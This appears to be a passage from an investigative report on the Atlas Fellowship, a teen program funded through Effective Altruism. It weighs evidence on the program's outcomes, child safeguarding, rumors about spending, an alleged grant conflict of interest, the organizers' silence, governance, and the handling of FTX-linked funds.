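The reported change in reasoning habits, from monthly to weekly use, has other weaknesses. Fellows compared themselves with a baseline survey from before the program, which is better than relying on memory. But the techniques included "noticing confusion" and "adjusting credences" (changing how confident one is in a belief), and someone who has just learned those names will recognize the habits more often even if their thinking hasn't changed. Fellows also knew which answer the staff hoped for, and they were several months older. Comparing them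 with the finalists would have shown how much of the change came from age alone, but correcting for the new vocabulary would have required a test of reasoning instead of a questionnaire.

The announcement gave several kinds of examples of how the program had transformed about 30% of fellows. Some had learned more about computer science or AI safety, some felt that adults had taken their arguments seriously for the first time, and some had made lasting friends. Only the first bears directly on recruitment. The published results don't cover whether fellows had changed their career plans or felt able to disagree with the staff, the two questions that would have tested the organizers' account.

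### Outside coverage and safeguards

Coverage of Atlas from outside the movement appears to be sparse and favorable. *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*, an article from an English school, reported that four of the school's students had won places in 2022. It named both funders, described the award as money for university tuition, and quoted a comment that the course had made the students think in ways they never had before. It raised no concern about recruitment.

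Journalists have been more critical of the wider movement, focusing mostly on university students. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) followed a student who moved from animal welfare to AI safety after joining an EA club, then planned to "funnel" the most promising members of a new group into the field. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, described a generation of students who had attended EA-adjacent summer camps in high school and then joined EA clubs at college. Critics of Atlas would predict that path, but neither article is evidence of what happened to Atlas fellows.

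An organizer of a 2026 bootcamp for online creators told Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* that "it's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," and that anyone who didn't try hard would end up running one by accident. The staff kept telling participants that they did not have to make content about AI, but participants felt that the organizers wanted them to. If people building their own audiences felt this pressure, teenagers may feel it too, even when organizers sincerely promise to respect their values.

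Outreach to teenagers has continued since Atlas closed. *Leaf Summer 2026*, a listing under "Building effective altruism" on a central EA website, offers ambitious teenagers five weeks of online courses about the world's most pressing problems. ESPR scheduled another camp for 16- to 19-year-olds in 2026, and its organizers planned one on AI and reasoning for ages 16 to 21. Both camps have a higher minimum age than Atlas, which accepted students as young as 13.

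At that age, child protection matters at least as much as ideas. Some comparable programs publish their arrangements. Summer Science Program's *For Parents & Families* says the program follows the host campus's or state's rules for protecting minors, often adds stricter ones, and has staff living in the dorms. Neither the surviving copy of Atlas's main page nor the April 2023 announcement mentions such rules, though Atlas may have given them to parents directly.

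Nobody in the February 2023 discussion accused Atlas of mistreating a student. But people close to these programs had reason to value written rules. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped run ESPR, had let a man assist there who invited a student under 18 to leave the camp early and go to a festival with him. Other staff had to step in. The man was later credibly accused of serious abuse, and the center called its decision to let him assist "particularly unwise." It did not believe that any student came to harm.

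## How open were the organizers and funders about spending and conflicts of interest?

In 2022, a critic on the EA Forum asked for a public justification of Atlas and an objective way to tell whether it was a good use of money. A more sympathetic reader could argue for the program as a risky bet on a few exceptional teenagers, but hadn't found such an argument on its website. That reader suggested looking at how fellows spent the money and what they achieved over the next 10 years. The critic agreed that such an argument might work but still wanted more public analysis of Atlas and other projects FTX had funded.

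Atlas could have provided some of this without 10 years of results, by publishing at the start how many successes it expected and what results would persuade it to stop.

In the February 2023 post about the $50,000 awards, the poster again asked for a justification and listed several rumors that they said were going around among fellows. Many of the replies were about the rumors.

### The table, the budget and the storeroom

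One rumor was that Atlas had spent $10,000 on a coffee table. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, replied that the table, which uses a magnet to pull a ball through sand and draw patterns, cost about $2,200. Vollmer had thought the purchase excessive, so Lightcone had bought the table from Atlas at list price a few months earlier, and Atlas paid nothing in the end. Habryka took the price from the manufacturer's website, not Atlas's receipt, but he knew about the resale firsthand, and nobody offered evidence for the higher figure.

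Some readers still thought $2,200 was too much. One argued that a $500 table would have helped conversation almost as much, and that spending an hour looking for one would have been worthwhile unless Habryka's time was worth more than $1,700 an hour. Another replied that it was worth more, because funders should be willing to pay $3.4 million a year for a second Habryka, but later decided that figure was too high. By then they were arguing about Lightcone's spending rather than Atlas's. The story suggests that somebody at Atlas made an extravagant purchase and that Vollmer then got the money back.

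The poster also said a contractor had told them that one of the co-founders had said, "I do not believe in budgets." Nobody confirmed the remark or supplied its context. Habryka didn't know where it came from, but described a policy at Lightcone that might give the same impression. Contractors renovating a hotel for Lightcone had kept interrupting its staff over small costs, so Lightcone told some of them that their budget was unlimited and that they only had to check before spending more than $15,000 on something new. Lightcone had gone somewhat over its overall budget as a result, and had kept closer accounts since FTX collapsed. Habryka was candid about Lightcone, but said he knew little about how Atlas made such decisions. Another commenter had heard rumors of a carefree attitude toward money at Atlas, but described their own evidence as "scattered, biased and unfair".

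A third rumor was that Atlas kept no inventory, bought more than it needed and replaced whatever it lost. Someone who had seen the storage rooms thought they were reasonably stocked for a venue in regular use. The person who posted the rumor then said the problem was that Atlas had no database of purchases, so someone could steal a laptop without anyone noticing. Nobody responded to this. Intellispect's copy of the 2023 tax return shows $188,876 of buildings and equipment after depreciation, so Atlas kept some record of its larger assets, but the figure doesn't show whether it tracked laptops.

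All these rumors were about fairly small sums. The table cost about a five-hundredth of what Atlas spent on its premises in 2023. There is also no sign in the returns that the founders were enriching themselves. The highest-paid officer, Vollmer, received $93,710 that year. According to a summary of Atlas's filings, the top salary was 2% of expenses, compared with a median of 11% for youth development organizations. This comparison makes Atlas look slightly better than it should, because a single salary is a smaller share of a large budget, but $93,710 is not a lavish salary in Berkeley.

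### Who paid for the LessWrong workshop?

The poster later claimed that Atlas money was also going to something other than the fellowship. According to LessWrong's announcement, Atlas was paying for a workshop for LessWrong readers. The poster had also received a screenshot that seemed to show an Atlas organizer encouraging someone to enter "Fellow" when claiming expenses, although that person had never applied to Atlas and had attended a different event. The poster asked whether Atlas had told Open Philanthropy about such plans when it applied for grants.

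The announcement is good evidence that Atlas funded the workshop. Whether Atlas was allowed to do so depends on which money it used. Open Philanthropy recommended the first $5 million for a summer program and scholarships for high school students, and a workshop for LessWrong readers doesn't obviously fit that purpose. But the December 2022 grant was for general support, which normally lets an organization decide how to spend the money. Atlas may also have used money from another donor.

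"Fellow" in the screenshot may have been the only suitable option on a form designed for the summer program. If so, the label was careless but harmless. But if the label went into the accounts unchanged, it would have made spending on outsiders look like spending on fellows. Neither Atlas nor Open Philanthropy explained the payments in the discussion.

### The alleged conflict of interest

The most serious allegation was that a co-founder had a personal connection to the Open Philanthropy employee who investigated the first Atlas grant. An investigator examines a proposal and advises whether to fund it, and a personal connection can bias that advice even if the investigator tries to be fair.

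Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that the investigator had followed the relationship disclosure policy, and that internal decision-makers had reviewed the disclosure and approved the investigator to continue working on the grant.

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires investigators to tell the organization about potentially relevant relationships, which decision-makers consider before approving a grant. Open Philanthropy doesn't refuse every grant where such a relationship exists, because it believes it would then miss some of its best opportunities. It used to include disclosures in its public write-ups, but in August 2017 it stopped doing this by default and removed most of the old disclosures, partly because some seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily.

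If the officer's account is right, the investigator did not hide a relevant relationship from Open Philanthropy. But the officer didn't say what the investigator disclosed, whether the alleged connection existed while Open Philanthropy was considering the grant, or whether anyone more independent checked the recommendation. The account also covers only the first grant. Habryka thought that there had been an indirect connection and that someone else had since taken over the grant. He had the impression that Open Philanthropy had handled the matter fine, but he wasn't confident. One reader asked whether the handover came before or after the connection began, and nobody answered.

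In a later summary of its conflict of interest policy, Open Philanthropy lists steps it may require after a disclosure. The mildest is to tell the other people approving the grant. It may also ask an independent reviewer to evaluate the proposal, or take the investigator off it entirely. The exact policy may have been different in 2022, but "approved to continue" rules out only the investigator's removal, so readers can't tell whether Open Philanthropy took either of the other steps. It could have said whether an independent person had reviewed the Atlas grant without disclosing anything about anyone's private life.

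On request, the forum's moderators put the passage about the connection into a simple letter-substitution code. They thought it was dangerous to spread personal information based on rumors, especially where a web search would find it. One user objected that readers needed to know about possible conflicts in organizations handling large sums, but later withdrew the comment. Another suggested that if the movement needed to check for such conflicts, a small team should do it and share the results only with those who needed them. That would protect people's privacy, but outsiders would have to trust the team.

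### Why Atlas didn't answer the post

An Atlas organizer wrote that they were not currently planning to respond because the post had done too much "collateral damage". They cited leaked documents, accusations against a student in the program and the exposure of former staff, and said they didn't want to encourage more of this. They also said they liked thoughtful critiques and were, in principle, interested in answering them.

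The complaints had a basis. The poster had linked to an internal plan for a school, which included a request not to share it, although one commenter pointed out that the request was easy to miss. The poster had also made an accusation against a student, which moderators called likely misleading. They removed two links from that passage and asked users to check damaging claims with the people concerned before publishing.

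Some readers thought that founders should not have to answer every rumor. One imagined Atlas having to explain that an item was not a coffee table but a larger piece of furniture, and then posting the receipt. This reader argued that projects would move much more slowly if people expected this every time. Another replied that answering the table rumor would take five or ten minutes, and that Habryka had just done it on Atlas's behalf. The second reader was unsure how to weigh the reassurance a reply could give newcomers who had no reason to trust the people involved against the risk that it would prolong the drama and expose its writer to more questions.

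The organizer had good reason not to debate a student's circumstances or a former colleague's private life in public, but that reason doesn't apply to why Atlas chose $50,000. As one reader suggested, Atlas could probably have copied its reasoning from an existing document. It could also have published the reasoning separately, without linking to the post or rewarding the poster. Atlas had no obligation to do this, since it wasn't asking the public for donations. But it taught teenagers to test their beliefs, and it would have set a better example by explaining its largest investment.

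The organizer was more generous toward critics in a follow-up to the refusal. They wrote that they tried to discourage people from breaking norms but were lenient with young people who did, and would give them several more chances.

### Should the poster have asked privately first?

The head of EA Funds, which Vollmer used to run, thought that the poster could have emailed Atlas and that this would have caused less controversy. The poster answered that most organizations ignored such messages, or took months to reply, until someone held them publicly accountable. As a compromise, a reader proposed emailing first, waiting a few weeks and publishing if no answer came, which the poster thought seemed like a good policy. Someone else thought a few weeks was too long, and would usually give an organization a week, or tell it the planned publication date and let it ask for more time.

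A private message would probably have corrected the stated price of the table, and checking with the student might have kept a misleading accusation off the forum. But asking privately might not have produced a public answer about the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy made its statement in reply to a public post, and Atlas still declined to reply. Asking first is a good way to get facts right, but critics can't rely on it to make organizations more open. Setting a deadline of a week or so for replies would have been little trouble for the poster.

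The poster had introduced the post as "a sincere question" that was not meant to cause controversy, but several readers didn't accept this. One described it as an attempted exposé presented as a set of questions, and strongly downvoted it for sharing private material and making personal allegations without researching them. This reader thought that anyone writing an exposé should first find out whether the accusations are true, and that the poster could have asked about the table, published the correct story and still argued that the purchase was a bad one. Another reader worried that the forum was starting to reward posts simply for being critical.

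One reader was, on balance, grateful to the poster, even though the post had hurt the reader's friends. The reader thought that agreeable people learn not to point out wrongdoing, and that the movement would lose idealistic young people if posts like this received only hostility.

The poster's questions about the size of the awards, the fellows' family incomes and the comparison with SPARC were fair, and much of the discussion they prompted was useful. But the poster also listed rumors without the reporting that an exposé needs. Publishing the two together gave Atlas a respectable reason to ignore both.

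### What outsiders could find out

Open Philanthropy published each of its grants to Atlas, but its descriptions are only a few sentences long. They give the amount, general purpose and area of work, but don't explain why Atlas needed $50,000 per student, what Open Philanthropy expected in return or how it would judge the results. In another forum discussion, one user argued that this was still better than usual, because large philanthropies rarely give public reasons for their grants. The user knew of only one, GiveWell, that published substantive reasons for every grant. Another suggestion was that Open Philanthropy could keep its short descriptions and reply in detail when a grant attracted serious criticism. This would have added a modest amount of work, since only two grants, including Atlas's, had recently attracted such criticism.

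The tax returns contain much more about spending, down to an $11,200 gift to GiveWell in 2023, but they came out too late for the February 2023 discussion. They also reveal less about who was supervising Atlas. Intellispect's copy of the 2023 return lists Vollmer as president and Mark Xu as a director until April of that year. From that April, it lists Aschenbrenner as president and the other two founders as treasurer and secretary, though the date for Aschenbrenner is cut off.

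This list is hard to reconcile with other accounts. After the February post, Atlas removed one of the co-founders from its website. The former junior counselor explained that this person had left in mid-December and that Atlas had told the fellows at the time. Yet all three founders are listed as officers for 2023. The co-founder may have left the staff and later joined the board, or the copy may have the dates wrong. Vollmer, whose term as president supposedly ended in April, was still announcing decisions for Atlas in November, and so evidently stayed with the organization after leaving the board.

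Atlas's board was small, and by Intellispect's dates, founders held two of its three seats from April 2023. In a general comment about EA organizations, Vollmer favored boards of three to six people, saying that members of larger boards tend to be less engaged and feel less responsible. A small board may understand a program better, but this one left few people in a position to challenge the founders.

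### What happened to the FTX money?

The FTX Future Fund listed its $5 million grant to Atlas in June 2022, five months before FTX went bankrupt. The movement's wiki says Atlas had received the money by July, but it cites only the fund's list, which doesn't show whether or when the fund paid.

Atlas appears to have received at least some of the FTX Future Fund's money. Grantable lists Atlas's 2022 revenue as $6.6 million, and Atlas reported $4.5 million in contributions for 2023. The total of $11.1 million exceeds the $8.8 million that came from Open Philanthropy. Even if a little of the 2022 revenue was rent, roughly $2 million must have come from other donors, and the FTX Future Fund was the only other large donor Atlas had named at its launch.

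The donors' tax returns don't fully show who funded Atlas. Grantable's list of grants to Atlas includes $3.8 million from National Philanthropic Trust in 2023, which equals the total of Open Philanthropy's second and third grants. Another $3 million came from Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and was probably part of Open Philanthropy's first grant. The largest funder on the list is Factor Philanthropy, whose $4.1 million doesn't match any announced grant. The list doesn't identify the original donors of that money. FTX doesn't appear by name, but it could have paid through another organization or through a company that doesn't file such returns.

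After a bankruptcy, the people recovering money for creditors can try to reclaim past gifts. Atlas's balance sheet for the end of 2023 shows no debt to FTX. Its liabilities were almost entirely unpaid awards, plus $14,690 in ordinary bills. Atlas could have settled a claim by then, or considered one too unlikely to record.

Vollmer defended taking money from FTX in general as the right decision given what people knew at the time. Posting as Jonas V, he wrote that he had estimated the yearly risk of FTX losing customers' money at 10% in November 2021 and 5% in March 2022. He had been thinking of hacking and bad investments, not fraud, and lost some of his own savings in the collapse. Although a 5% risk is little reason to refuse a grant, it is a reason to keep the money safe when a 14-year-old has to wait four years for it.

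Atlas had told fellows that their awards would go into a trust fund. Its accounts list the awards as an ordinary debt and show nothing held in escrow or custody for others. This suggests that Atlas kept the money itself and that fellows could have lost their awards if it had failed. At the end of 2023, Atlas had $2.9 million in cash, expected another $0.9 million in grants, and owed $3.1 million in awards. A year later, it had $2.2 million in assets and owed recipients $1.64 million, so it still had enough to pay them.
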